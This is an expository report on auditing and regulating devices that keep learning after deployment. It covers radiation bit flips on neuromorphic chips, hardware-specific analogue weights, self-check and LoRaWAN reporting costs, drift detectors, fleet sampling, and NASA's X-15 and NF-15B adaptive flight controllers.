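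The six long runs lasted about four hours each, enough for around a dozen such hits. In two of them, accuracy suddenly fell by a large amount. Nijsink and colleagues suspect faults outside the synaptic memory, since accuracy declined gradually when they simulated flipped weights. They didn't have enough beam time for long runs with learning off, so the experiment can't show whether learning contributed to the two drops, had no effect on them, or prevented others.

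To study longer exposure, the researchers simulated bit flips at the rate they had measured. After each period of simulated radiation, one version went through a full round of learning while the other stayed frozen. With 20 hours of beam exposure between rounds, the two performed about equally well. A 120-hour period does heavy damage, as it would flip about 365 of the relevant bits, or 3.6% of them. With that much exposure between rounds, both versions could lose accuracy early on, but over 45 simulations the learning version tended to stabilise and stay more accurate after several periods.

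Learning also needed little extra hardware as a form of protection. It increased the main logic circuits by 21% and required no extra memory, while keeping three copies of the neuron and synapse memories would have increased their total size from 36 to 108 kilobytes. But triplicated memory corrects an error at once, whereas learning only partly compensates for it over time. The evidence for repair comes from simulations that did not reproduce the sudden collapses seen in the beam.

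### Learning, damage or tampering?

Measuring flips with learning off points to a general problem for weight provenance, the account of where a set of weights came from and what changed it. If an ODIN synapse goes from 4 to 5 (100 to 101 in binary), the cause could be one learning step, a single neutron, or someone writing to the memory, and the stored value is the same in each case. A change from 4 to 0 (100 to 000) also takes only one flipped bit, though learning would need four steps to produce it.

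When a chip repairs itself by learning, its history becomes even harder to recover. The chip adjusts its remaining weights until it works well again, so the repaired model matches neither the audited model nor the damaged one. An accuracy test might show no problem. Switching learning off would make unexplained changes easier to spot, but the chip could no longer compensate for damage.

A device could instead check whether each weight looks plausible. *RobustNCL* (Putra, Zhou and Shafique, 2026) records the smallest and largest weight in each layer and treats anything outside that range as a fault. It replaces a faulty weight with zero, the nearest limit or the layer's most common value. It updates the limits as the network learns and keeps them in memory that resists radiation. In simulations on a graphics processor, the best version's accuracy stayed within 0.5% of a fault-free network's,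 even with five flipped bits in every 10,000.

The check works well there because the weights are 32-bit floating-point numbers, so flipping one bit can change a weight enormously. Flipping the highest exponent bit of 0.5 turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which is easy to catch, but flipping the sign bit gives −0.5, which is probably within the normal range. On ODIN, the check would catch nothing if a layer already uses every value from 0 to 7. Because the limits follow the learned weights, a gradual change learned from bad data would move the limits too.

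A check on the weights can also miss faults elsewhere. *On the Trustworthiness of Spiking Neural Networks and Neuromorphic Systems* (Spyrou, Stratigopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which flipped bits in a chip's routing memory could change how its neurons were connected. Flips can also hit ODIN's learning switches, which take up a quarter of its synaptic memory. If the 492 flips were spread evenly, about 123 of them hit a switch and left the weight unchanged. Such a flip could let a supposedly locked synapse start learning, and its weight would look normal until then.

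An attacker could alter learned synapses by writing to the memory or by influencing what the chip learns from. Nazari, Gubbi and colleagues (2024) warn in *Securing On-Chip Learning* that on-chip learning opens the learning process itself to manipulation, but they review the risks and do not measure how often attacks succeed. Kaczmarek (2026) tested defences on a physical Akida chip in a small workshop study, *Benchmarking the Energy Cost of Assurance in Neuromorphic Edge Robotics*, and found that defences that included damping unstable synapses made hostile inputs less successful.

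Tampering with the learned weights of a neuromorphic device is a plausible risk, but there is little direct evidence of how likely it is. There appears to be no published case of an attacker doing this to a device in ordinary use. There is stronger evidence that tampering would be hard to distinguish from learning, because researchers with full access to ODIN's memory had to turn learning off to count accidental changes. A device that has to keep learning would need some record of its updates, such as the signed logs discussed later.

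### Weights that work on only one chip

Testing a copy of a misbehaving device's weights works for ODIN and Loihi 2 if the investigator also copies the rest of the chip's state and settings. It may not work for analogue chips, because each chip's weights have adapted to its own hardware.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called this "mortal computation" in 2022. The learned values are useful only for one specific piece of hardware, so the computation "dies with the hardware" (Hinton, quoted in Kleiner, *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, 2024). Ordinary programs and weights, by contrast, can run on any suitable machine. Hinton saw an advantage in giving up this portability. According to the abstract of his lecture *Two Paths to Intelligence* (Centre for the Future of Intelligence, 2023), analogue hardware could use very little power if a learning algorithm exploited each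 chip's peculiarities.

After its owner's correction, the wristband from earlier had weights of (2.16, −0.53) and wrongly logged a gravel ride as a walk, with a probability of 0.53. Suppose an investigator copies those weights to a second, analogue wristband whose first synapse is 12% weaker than the original's and whose second is 12% stronger. The copy gives the same ride a 0.49 probability of being a walk and correctly logs it as a bicycle ride, so the investigator can't reproduce the owner's complaint even with the right weights.

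Even the original chip may not repeat its error when given the same input. Wunderlich and colleagues sent the same input through the same synapse twice with the same settings, and electrical noise made the neuron fire at different times. An investigator would have to repeat each test many times and report how often the error occurs.

Kleiner suggests that mortal computation could be understood either as ordinary computation whose details nobody fully knows, or as something that depends on physical properties beyond ordinary computation. Under the first interpretation, someone could in principle measure every component of a chip and build an accurate simulation. That would be a large task for a chip with thousands of slightly different, drifting components, and the simulation would be only as accurate as the measurements.

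Measurements on real and modelled hardware support the concern. *Cross-chip transfer in quantum photonic neural networks* (2026) reports that training a network that computes with light on one device reduced its error to about one part in a million, but didn't ensure that the same settings would work on other devices. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) concludes that developers must train, or at least fine-tune, an analogue network on the system that will run it. If the weights drift, the system may also need periodic retraining.

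The severity of the problem varies between analogue chips and depends partly on the training method. In *Bulk-Switching Memristor-based Compute-In-Memory Module for Deep Neural Network Training* (2023), models trained in the usual floating-point format lost a lot of accuracy when moved to another memristor chip. Models trained with a mixed-precision method, which takes the hardware's coarse weight updates into account, lost little, and one image network lost less than 2%. *Perfecting Imperfect Physical Neural Networks with Transferable Robustness using Sharpness-Aware Training* (2024) also reports reliable transfer between devices after training that favours weights in which small errors do little harm.

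Such a copy could replace a broken chip, but it is weaker evidence about what the original did in a particular case. Two chips with the same average accuracy can make different mistakes, and an accident investigation may depend on one of those mistakes. Hinton's lecture describes another way to transfer what an analogue chip has learned, by training a new chip to imitate the old one's outputs. He calls this slow and painful, and it produces a new model that also needs testing.

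The most direct evidence comes from testing the owner's unit with learning switched off, so that the test doesn't change it. But that unit may be in use, far away or destroyed. *Mortal Computation* (2023) notes that when such hardware fails, its knowledge and behaviour are lost too, including its "quirks", which are often what an investigator most needs to see.

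## What a small device can store, compute and report about itself

A learning device bolted to a remote pump or bridge is hard to bring into a laboratory and test with learning switched off, so its maker has to rely on what the device can check about itself and transmit. The smallest devices can check and transmit little, because learning already takes most of their memory and a low-power radio carries only a few bytes at a time.

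### Learning takes the memory first

Pavan and colleagues restricted their survey to devices with working memory (RAM) of around a megabyte, clock speeds under 500 megahertz and power use under 500 milliwatts. Many of the devices they found are much smaller:

| Type of processor | RAM | Clock speed | Active power | Kind of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest processors | 8–264 kB | 5–133 MHz | 1–50 mW | Almost always for a single change in the data |
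| Standard microcontrollers | 60–512 kB | 64–480 MHz | 20–600 mW | Mostly for a single change, with one continual-learning system |
| Parallel low-power chips | 15 kB–64 MB | 100–400 MHz | 10–66 mW | Single changes, and most continual learning |

The power figures for the first two types are estimates from datasheets.

Peak RAM is what usually decides whether a device can learn at all. The program and the frozen weights can stay in flash, the slower memory that keeps its contents without power. During an update, though, RAM has to hold several things at once:

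peak RAM = feature extractor + stored examples + learning procedure + classifier

An update fails if the total memory in use exceeds the chip's RAM, even briefly. Harvard Edge estimates that training needs three to five times as much memory as inference, so a network that uses 40 kilobytes to classify a reading might need 120 to 200 kilobytes to learn from it. The firmware also needs some RAM, although most of the surveyed papers treat all of the chip's RAM as available.

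Stored examples often take up more of a device's memory than anything else, especially in continual learning, which usually relies on replaying them during training. The devices that change most over their lives are therefore likely to have the least memory left for checking those changes. The stored examples can't provide a fair test either, because the device trains on them.

Published results make it hard to tell how much spare capacity a given system leaves. Many papers report the memory for the classifier and its updates but omit the stored examples. Papers also differ in whether they report energy per example, per batch, per pass through the data, per learning event or per complete run. If a device uses 2 millijoules per example and makes ten passes through 1,000 examples, one paper could report 2 millijoules and another 20 joules for the same procedure. Pavan and colleagues found no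 energy figures for systems that track repeated changes in the data, where the energy used by small updates adds up for as long as the device runs.

### Few labels and no trial run

A device can measure its own accuracy only if it has correct answers to compare against. Pavan and colleagues found that papers about new learning methods generally assume plenty of labelled data, while the systems that work in real applications use very little. Some rely on the user for a few labelled examples. A small drone took its labels from a second sensor, and some brain and gesture interfaces have the wearer perform a set sequence of movements, so that each recording can be labelled with the right movement. Anomaly detectors often use no labels and learn what is normal on site.

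A label used for training can't also be used in an independent test. In the sample settings for Texas Instruments' toolkit, each class gets ten examples for training, five for tuning and five for testing. That is enough to demonstrate the software, but if a model gets all five test examples of a class right, its true error rate on that class could still be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level.

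Pavan and colleagues list three constraints that define on-device learning: limited hardware, scarce labels and a lack of validation before field operation. A pump monitor's final weights depend partly on the pump, the mounting and the weather at a site the maker has never seen. If a bearing is already worn when the monitor starts learning, the monitor may learn to treat wear as normal. Testing the learning procedure on healthy bearings at the factory would not reveal this.

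If a device learns only once, a technician could visit the site and test it before anyone relies on it, but a device that keeps learning would need repeated visits.

### The cost of a self-check

Consider an invented pump monitor with 32,768 weights of one byte each, or 32 kilobytes. To compare its current behaviour with the audited model's, it could keep the following in flash:

- a second copy of the weights, which takes 32 kilobytes;
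- a held-out test set of 200 labelled recordings of 512 bytes each, which takes 100 kilobytes.

Neither has to occupy much RAM, since the monitor can read one recording at a time while the device isn't learning. Reading doesn't wear out flash memory. If the maker also stores the audited model's 200 answers, the monitor only has to run the updated model.

The time and energy used depend on how often the monitor runs the test. If each recording takes 50 milliseconds to process at 30 milliwatts, one test takes 10 seconds and uses 0.3 joules. A daily test uses little of either. Testing after every update, with one update a minute, would occupy a sixth of the monitor's time and use 432 joules a day, which would drain a 2,400-joule coin cell in under six days.

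If the feature extractor is frozen, the self-test needs less memory and computation, because the maker can store the extractor's output for each factory recording, perhaps 64 bytes, and the monitor reruns only the last layer. But this test can't detect a fault in the sensor or the extractor, and the factory recordings may not resemble those from the pump it now monitors.

Saving what the device has learned wears out flash memory, because the chip has to erase a whole page before rewriting it. STMicroelectronics guarantees at least 10,000 cycles for one of its microcontrollers, and a reply on Nordic Semiconductor's developer forum, *Is there data on flash durability?*, gives the same minimum for a common Bluetooth chip. Microchip's *FLASH NVM AC Electrical Specifications* lists 20,000 cycles, or 100,000 with a slower erase procedure. At 10,000 cycles, a monitor that overwrites its saved weights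 every minute could reach the limit in a week. Hourly saves would take 14 months and daily saves 27 years.

A log of hashes stores less data. STMicroelectronics' *How to use EEPROM emulation on STM32 MCUs* describes software that spreads writes over at least two pages. If each entry takes 64 bytes and each page holds 2 kilobytes, two pages can take 640,000 entries before wearing out, or 444 days of one entry a minute. But they hold only about the last hour of entries at a time, and keeping a full year would take 34 megabytes. Writing also interrupts other work. According to Nordic Semiconductor's documentation, the processor halts during a write. Microchip's slower erase takes 8 milliseconds, long enough for a controller that takes a reading every millisecond to miss several.

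### Fifty hours to send 32 kilobytes

The maker could avoid most self-checks by collecting the weights and testing them on a larger computer, if the chip allows its weights to be read out. A phone on Wi-Fi could send 32 kilobytes almost instantly. Many remote sensors instead use LoRaWAN, a radio protocol that is slow but has a long range and uses little power.

A LoRaWAN message can carry up to 51 bytes of data at the three slowest European settings, according to The Things Network's *EU863-870 MHz Band*. The slowest setting has the longest range. *Accelerating Update Broadcasts Over LoRaWAN Downlink via D2D Cooperation* (Singh and Borkotoky, 2026) reports that a 50-byte message takes about 2.8 seconds to send at that setting. The standard airtime formula in *GLo-MAPPO* (2025) gives 2.79 seconds for 51 bytes of data plus 13 bytes of addressing and checks.

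Devices must also stay silent most of the time so that others can use the band. CEPT's *ERC Recommendation 70-03* (2025), a common reference for European regulators, allows a device to transmit for at most 1% of the time between 868 and 868.6 megahertz, unless it listens for a free channel first. (CEPT amended the recommendation again in February 2026, according to its *Related Documents* page.) For the pump monitor's weights, this gives

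messages = 32,768 / 51, rounded up = 643

airtime = 643 × 2.79 s ≈ 1,800 s, or 30 minutes

total time = 1,800 s / 0.01 = 180,000 s, or 50 hours

Some networks are stricter. The Things Network, a shared LoRaWAN service, caps each device at 30 seconds of transmission a day, which is ten of these messages. These are the results for different reports:

| What the monitor sends | Messages | Total time under the 1% rule | Days under the 30-second cap |
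|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, slowest setting | 643 | 50 hours | 65 |
| All weights, fast setting with 222-byte messages | 148 | 1.5 hours | 2 |
| A 650-byte last layer, slowest setting | 13 | 1 hour | 2 |
| A 32-byte hash, slowest setting | 1 | 4 minutes, mostly silence | 1 |

The 50 hours is a minimum, because it leaves no time for resending lost messages or sending the monitor's ordinary readings. A European band that allows devices to transmit 10% of the time would cut it to five hours. In the United States, the slowest setting carries 11 bytes per message, according to Semtech's *Packet Size Considerations*, so the same weights would need 2,979 messages.

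The monitor would also have to stop learning while it transmits its weights, or save a fixed copy and send that. Otherwise the maker would receive some weights from Monday and others from Wednesday, a combination the device never ran.

A device can send less data by reporting only the changes to its model. In *Federated Learning for Remote IoT over LPWAN*, Bandaru, Singh and colleagues (2026) simulated seven devices that jointly learned to recognise faulty sensor signals from a bridge. They cut each update from 8,420 kilobytes to about 5 by keeping only the largest 0.1% of the changes, lowering their precision and compressing the result. With a perfect connection, accuracy was about 85%, compared with 90% for full updates, and the better settings reached about 83% with simulated radio losses. The smaller updates are worth the lost accuracy for training, but they are poorly suited to an audit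 because they leave out 99.9% of the changes, and many small changes can together alter a decision.

A hash is by far the smallest report, but it shows only whether the weights have changed, which is expected in a device that is supposed to learn. A monitor that has adapted well to its pump and one that has stopped detecting worn bearings would both send a hash that differs from the audited one. The hash is more useful for the frozen layers, because the maker can check those with one message and collect only the weights of the layers that learn.

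Repairs have to travel over the same link. Singh and Borkotoky calculate that a 10-kilobyte update takes at least 15 hours to broadcast at the slowest setting. In their simulation of 400 devices, letting updated devices pass fragments to their neighbours cut delivery time at the edge of the network from 42 hours to 45 minutes. Sharing fragments works because every device needs the same file, so it wouldn't speed up the collection of learned weights, which differ from device to device.

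### Cheap alarms and what they miss

A drift detector compares recent data with a reference set and raises an alarm if they differ too much. Its report can be a single bit. One common measure is the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of reference readings in range i, and qᵢ is the share of new readings in the same range.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, tested five detectors on a public set of income records with 14 characteristics per person. Each test simulated 30 days of monitoring. To count false alarms, Singh drew every day's batch from the reference data, so nothing had really changed. The table gives the average number of days with a false alarm for PSI and two statistical tests, Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

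| Records per day | PSI | KS | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 300 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

PSI gives so many false alarms on small batches because a few records rarely spread evenly over ten ranges. With 50 records, the average PSI from chance alone is about 0.18 per characteristic, just below the alarm threshold of 0.2, and any of the 14 characteristics checked each day can cross it. A sleep tracker that makes one recording a night would need more than six months to collect 200 recordings.

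MMD detected almost none of the changes that Singh later introduced by shifting people's ages by 5 to 20 years, although its results in the table look excellent. KS did best, detecting up to 90% of the days with drift. Singh reports that a stricter threshold reduced false alarms but increased misses, but the detailed counts are identical with and without it, so the size of that trade-off is unclear. Real sensors may cause more false alarms than these records did, since readings taken seconds apart tend to resemble one another.

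*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains a more basic limitation of these detectors. Without labels, they can detect a change in the inputs but not a change in the right answer for the same input. They also don't examine the model. When the wristband began to misread gravel rides after its owner's correction, a detector that watched the motion data would have missed the problem, because the owner was moving as before.

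The device might use a few bytes better by reporting how often the audited copy and the current model disagree on live readings, similar to the disagreement rate described earlier. This needs no labels, and the monthly count fits in one message, but it roughly doubles the computation. It also misses changes that affect only rare events, such as a bearing failure that hasn't happened yet.

### What the weights reveal about the owner

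If a maker chose on-device learning for privacy, uploading test recordings would defeat the purpose, and uploading weights can partly defeat it too.

Changes in the wristband's weights can reveal how its owner moved. The owner's correction moved the two weights by 0.16 and 0.47. The update rule multiplies the motion reading by a single number, so the changes have the same 1:3 ratio as the reading, (0.5, 1.5). Anyone with the update rule and the weights from before and after the correction could work out that the owner's arm hardly swung while the wrist shook. Thousands of later updates would blur that record, but a maker that collected the weights often enough to track drift closely would also see the owner's movements more clearly.

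Differential privacy reduces this risk by adding calibrated noise, so that nobody can reliably infer one person's data from what the devices send. Harvard Edge estimates that in federated learning it can increase communication by two to ten times and reduce accuracy by 1% to 5%. It also makes a single unsafe device harder for an auditor to find, because it limits any one participant's effect on the combined result. Devices could instead test themselves and send only a pass or a fail, which reveals far less. The maker would then have to trust the device's own report, a problem that signed attestations are meant to solve.

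### Finding one unsafe device in a thousand

Once the devices in a fleet learn separately, a test of one no longer covers the rest, so the maker has to sample them. If a share p of a large fleet has become unsafe, the chance that a random sample of n devices includes at least one of them is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, n must be at least

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If one device in a thousand is unsafe, p is 0.001 and n is 2,995. At one in a hundred the maker needs to test 299 devices, and at one in ten thousand it needs to test 29,956. A small fleet needs somewhat fewer tests, because the maker doesn't test the same device twice. For example, about 2,590 would be enough for a fleet of 10,000 with ten unsafe devices.

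The calculation also assumes that the test always recognises an unsafe device. If the test catches only half of unsafe devices, the sample must be 5,990. The same formula applies to a test set on a single device. To have a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs once in a thousand recordings, the pump monitor would need 2,995 recordings (1.5 megabytes) instead of its current 200.

Random sampling is the hardest condition to meet. The easiest devices to test are those that have good connections, belong to owners who agreed to share data, or have come in for repair. An unsafe monitor may be more likely to be at an unusual site with a poor signal. If unsafe devices were only a tenth as likely as others to end up in the sample, the maker would need about 30,000 devices for the same 95% chance. The maker could draw serial numbers at random and follow up on every device selected, including those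 that don't respond, but that would require site visits and persuading owners who declined.

The result also goes out of date, because the sampled devices keep learning after the test. Finding one unsafe device doesn't show which others are unsafe. In the fleet of 10,000, a random sample of 2,995 would contain about three of the ten unsafe devices on average, leaving about seven in use.

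## Aircraft, medical devices and the rules for systems that learn in service

Aviation has the longest record of machines that adjust themselves in use. NASA flew an adaptive controller on the X-15 rocket plane in the 1960s and neural networks that learned in flight on a modified F-15 in the 2000s. Its engineers published detailed accounts of what worked and what went wrong. Makers of consumer and industrial devices have published almost nothing comparable. Even so, regulators have had to decide how to treat systems that change after approval.

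### A controller that changed its own gains

A flight controller compares how fast an aircraft is rotating with how fast the pilot wants it to rotate, then moves the control surfaces to reduce the difference, called the error. The gain sets how far they move for a given error. With a gain of 0.5, the controller moves the tail by 2 degrees for an error of 4 degrees per second. Near the edge of space, the air is so thin that even a large movement has little effect, so the gain should be high. In dense air, the same gain would make the aircraft overcorrect and oscillate.

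One of the three X-15s carried the MH-96, a controller that set its own gains. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the controller raised each gain until the control loop was on the verge of instability and oscillated slightly, then raised or lowered the gain according to the size of the oscillation. It needed no measurements of the air and no accurate model of the aircraft.

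The MH-96's adaptation was much simpler than neural learning. It adjusted three gains, one each for pitch, roll and yaw, by a rule that engineers had fixed in advance. The gains followed current conditions and kept nothing from earlier flights. But as with a learning device, nobody had chosen the settings in use at any moment and tested them on the ground.

The MH-96 worked well for most of its 65 flights. Pilots preferred it to the fixed-gain system for flights out of the atmosphere, and it damped oscillations earlier during re-entry. It also coped with changes to the aircraft. When engineers once coated half of the horizontal tail with experimental material, making that side an inch thicker than the other, the handling didn't change.

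The same ability hid information from the pilots. They generally didn't notice when electronic components failed, partly because the gains adjusted to compensate. They were also uneasy about losing familiar cues, such as the change in trim that normally confirms the landing gear has moved.

The controller's most serious weakness appeared when it commanded the X-15's control surfaces to move faster than their limit of 26 degrees per second. A surface commanded to swing 5 degrees each way once a second needs a peak speed of 5 × 2π, or 31 degrees per second, so it would fall behind. That delay makes a control loop less stable. On two flights, large signals also masked the small oscillation that the MH-96 used to set its gain. The gain rose when it should have fallen, and the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll.

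### The accident in 1967

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams died when the same X-15 broke up. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), this was the only aerospace flight accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

The accident began with an electrical disturbance, not with the MH-96 adaptive controller. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reports that a minute after launch, the motor of a wingtip experiment began arcing and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Adams soon reported malfunction lights. Later he switched to manual control of the small rockets that steer the aircraft in thin air, and a minute after that he reported a spin. The X-15 came out of the spin after three turns, upside down and diving.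 Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began driving the control surfaces back and forth at full speed. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that.

Accounts differ on how much blame the pilot deserves. A memorial page, *Michael J. Adams*, summarises the original board's view that distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo led Adams to let the aircraft drift off its heading. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected the early part of the flight, and thought the X-15 would very likely have been recoverable if ground controllers had aborted the mission when they saw signs of trouble. They attribute the aircraft's destruction to loads from the oscillating control surfaces. Switching off the MH-96 would probably have prevented the oscillation, and the evidence suggests Adams forgot this step under extremely high workload.

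Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate near its maximum gain, but they had treated the fault as benign because on its own it usually was. An article on lessons from the accident (NASA, 2015) describes a similar misjudgement about the experiment's motor, which had flown safely on the X-15 at lower altitudes. Jeb Orr, who worked on the later review, warned that designers relying only on simulation might have missed the oscillation, which an older, simpler mathematical method revealed. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (an analysis of the MH-96's role) proposes a controller that accounts for the limits of the control surfaces.

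NASA applied these lessons to the Space Launch System, its large rocket. A fixed controller steers the rocket, and a simple adaptive part makes the controller more responsive when errors grow too large and less responsive when unwanted oscillations appear. Engineers tested the system on an F/A-18 in 2013, flying more than 100 rocket-like trajectories. They chose a design they could analyse with the standard measures of stability, which are harder to apply to a neural network.

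### Neural networks that learned in flight

The F-15 project, which aimed to help pilots keep control of a damaged aircraft, was much closer to on-device learning. A conventional controller was designed to make the F-15 respond like an ideal reference aircraft, and three small networks learned corrections for the remaining error. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes a version with only 23 weights: seven for pitch, six for roll and ten for yaw.

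Each network multiplied its inputs, B, by its weights, W, and added up the results. It then updated each weight 80 times a second by the rule

ΔW = −G(U × B + L × |U| × W) × Δt

Here U is the controller's error signal, G sets the speed of learning, and Δt is 0.0125 seconds. The term with L pulls the weight back towards zero. With invented values of G = 0.5, U = 1, B = −0.4, L = 0.1 and W = 0.2, one update raises the weight by only 0.0024, but a second of the same error raises it by about 0.19. If the error persisted, the weight would keep rising and level off at 4.

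The engineers therefore added two restrictions. They gave each weight a fixed limit, which was −0.5 for one of the pitch weights. They also added a dead zone, in which errors below a threshold caused no learning. They set the threshold at 120% of the errors seen in simulated, moderately aggressive flying with no failure, so that the networks wouldn't keep adapting to trivial errors.

### Two pilots, two sets of weights

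In the first set of tests, the team simulated a jammed stabilator, one of the two movable tail surfaces that control both pitch and roll. Two pilots then flew in close formation with another aircraft and rated the handling from 1 (best) to 10. Ratings below 4 are satisfactory. Without a failure, both gave the F-15 a 2 for precise tracking. With the failure, they gave these ratings:

| Position of jammed surface | Pilot | Learning off | Learning on |
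|---|---|---|---|
| Normal position | A | 5, then 3 on a later flight | 3 |
| Normal position | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees off | A | 3 | 2 |
| 2 degrees off | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees off | A | 3 | 3 |
| 4 degrees off | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Learning generally improved the response in pitch. In one of Pilot A's tests, it also reduced the unwanted roll from pitch commands by about 30%. But in two of Pilot B's tests, it produced a pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses reinforce each other. The aircraft, the failures and the learning rule were the same for both pilots, so the difference came from how each pilot flew and what the networks learned from it. These tests measured on a real aircraft the same divergence described earlier for wristbands with different owners.

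Bosworth and Williams-Hayes also investigated the oscillation by putting the weights recorded at the end of each test into a mathematical model of the aircraft and changing them one at a time. The main cause was a single weight that fed roll signals into the pitch controls. It had grown to 0.33 because it reduced another unwanted effect of the failure. Changing a different weight, in the roll network, from −0.15 to −0.5 would have restored a normal response. That weight hardly changed in flight because, even during the oscillation, the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone, which was meant to prevent the network from learning too much.

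Few learning devices would allow such a clear diagnosis. Every weight on the F-15 had a known role, and the aircraft recorded the weights as they changed. The pilots were learning too. Pilot A's rating without adaptation went from 5 to 3 after more practice with the same failure, which left less for the networks to improve. Both pilots also began moving the stick diagonally without realising it, which changed the data the networks learned from.

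### Better stability, but no final weights

A second set of tests made the F-15 less stable in pitch by changing how its canards, the small wings near the nose, responded to the airflow. Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, reports the phase margin, a standard measure of how much extra delay a control loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. A higher margin is safer:

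| Setting of simulated failure | Phase margin, learning off | Phase margin, learning on |
|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 47.3° | 47.1° |
| −1.00 | 41.3° | 47.3° |
| −1.25 | 27.6° | 41.3° |
| −1.50 | 17.4° | 46.3° |

At the most severe setting flown with learning, the networks nearly tripled the margin. This is some of the best evidence that learning in service can make a machine safer, because the alternative was a fixed controller that no longer suited the aircraft.

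However, to calculate these figures, Bosworth had to treat the weights as constant and used their average during a test manoeuvre, a choice the paper calls somewhat arbitrary. The weights actually kept changing, especially with larger failures. When the pilot repeated the manoeuvre at −1.50 without resetting the networks, one weight reached its limit. The aircraft followed the reference model more closely, but its margin against faster oscillations shrank. More learning of this kind could eventually have set off vibrations in the airframe.

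The networks' learning rule did not prevent this, because it reduced tracking error without measuring stability. An auditor who looked only at how well the aircraft followed commands would have seen steady improvement while the safety margin was falling.

### Limiting what the networks could do

Nobody could test the final weights before take-off, so the team tested the learning software and added safeguards to check its output. Larson, Burken and colleagues explain in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* that the networks ran on a single processor with no backup, while the flight-critical computers that checked their commands had four redundant channels. If a check failed, the aircraft returned to its conventional controls.

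The first monitor switched the networks off whenever the aircraft left a permitted range of speed, altitude, angle or acceleration. Simulations showed this was too late. When a network suddenly commanded the aircraft to pitch up as hard as it could, the monitor acted at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. In a similar roll test, the monitor never acted.

The engineers then built a "floating limiter". It places a moving window around the network's command, and the window can follow the command only slowly. Brief, fast corrections stay inside the window and pass through unchanged. If the command keeps pushing in one direction, it hits the edge, and three things follow:

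- The limiter holds the command to the window's slower rate.
- It sends a signal that stops the network from learning.
- If the problem lasts more than a fraction of a second (0.10 seconds in pitch, 0.25 in roll and yaw), it disconnects the network.

With the floating limiter, the same pitch fault peaked at about 2.3 g. In another simulation, the limiter kept loads on the front of the aircraft below 80% of the design limit, compared with over 200% without it. The team repeated such tests, inserting a fault at every half-second of a manoeuvre, so 20 seconds of flying took 40 simulations.

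Bosworth's project slides, *F-15 IFCS*, report that the only safety disconnections in flight followed very aggressive pilot inputs. That is encouraging, but the monitors were meant to stop violent commands, and Pilot B's oscillation was a subtler fault that developed while the networks were working as designed. The tests also had advantages that few products share, including a trained pilot who could switch the networks off and a control room where engineers watched the weights change.

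### Little evidence from products

No comparable service record appears to exist for the learning microcontrollers, sensors and neuromorphic chips described earlier. Their makers publish features and demonstrations, but not how many units learn in use, how much the weights change, or how often learning has caused a fault.

The lack of reported failures is weak evidence of safety. Unless someone saved the weights, a fault that a device learned would look like any other malfunction. An owner would probably reset or replace the device, which would destroy the evidence. Successes are also hard to verify, because a maker would need to compare the device with a frozen copy under the same conditions.

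The best-documented commercial cases involve models that a company updates centrally, such as Cursor's. The iLet, an insulin pump that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared in 2023, is a closer example. The user starts it by entering a body weight, and the pump then keeps adjusting its doses to the person's glucose readings. The Bionic Pancreas Research Group tested it in a trial of 326 people with type 1 diabetes, reported in *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (2022). Over 13 weeks, average HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the pump and stayed at 7.7% with usual care. Like the MH-96, the pump adapts the settings of a controller and doesn't retrain a neural network. Its clearance is good evidence that a regulator will accept a device that tunes itself to each patient, but the trial doesn't show how a network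 with thousands of changing weights would perform.

### Aviation: approval for frozen models only

European aviation guidance excludes systems that learn in operation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, in 2024. It covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but only if all learning happens before approval and the model is then frozen. The F-15's networks would therefore be outside its scope.

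The industry standard meant to support such approvals, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, had a target date of June 2026, and the plans for its first issue also concentrated on models trained offline. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) similarly separates "learned" systems, whose behaviour is fixed, from "learning" ones that keep changing.

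These exclusions leave a company that wants to certify learning in flight with no agreed way to show that it is safe, though they don't amount to a finding that it is unsafe. A maker can still improve a frozen model by collecting data, retraining on the ground and submitting the new version as a design change. The aircraft then always runs an audited model, but it can't adapt to damage within seconds, which was the purpose of the F-15 project.

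### Medicine: approving the change in advance

The FDA began from a similar position. In a 2019 discussion paper, it noted that the AI devices it had authorised so far typically used "locked" algorithms, which give the same result for the same input and don't change with use. Normally, the maker of such a device needs a new review before any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA recognised that this process poorly suited software meant to improve often, and proposed reviewing some changes before they happened.

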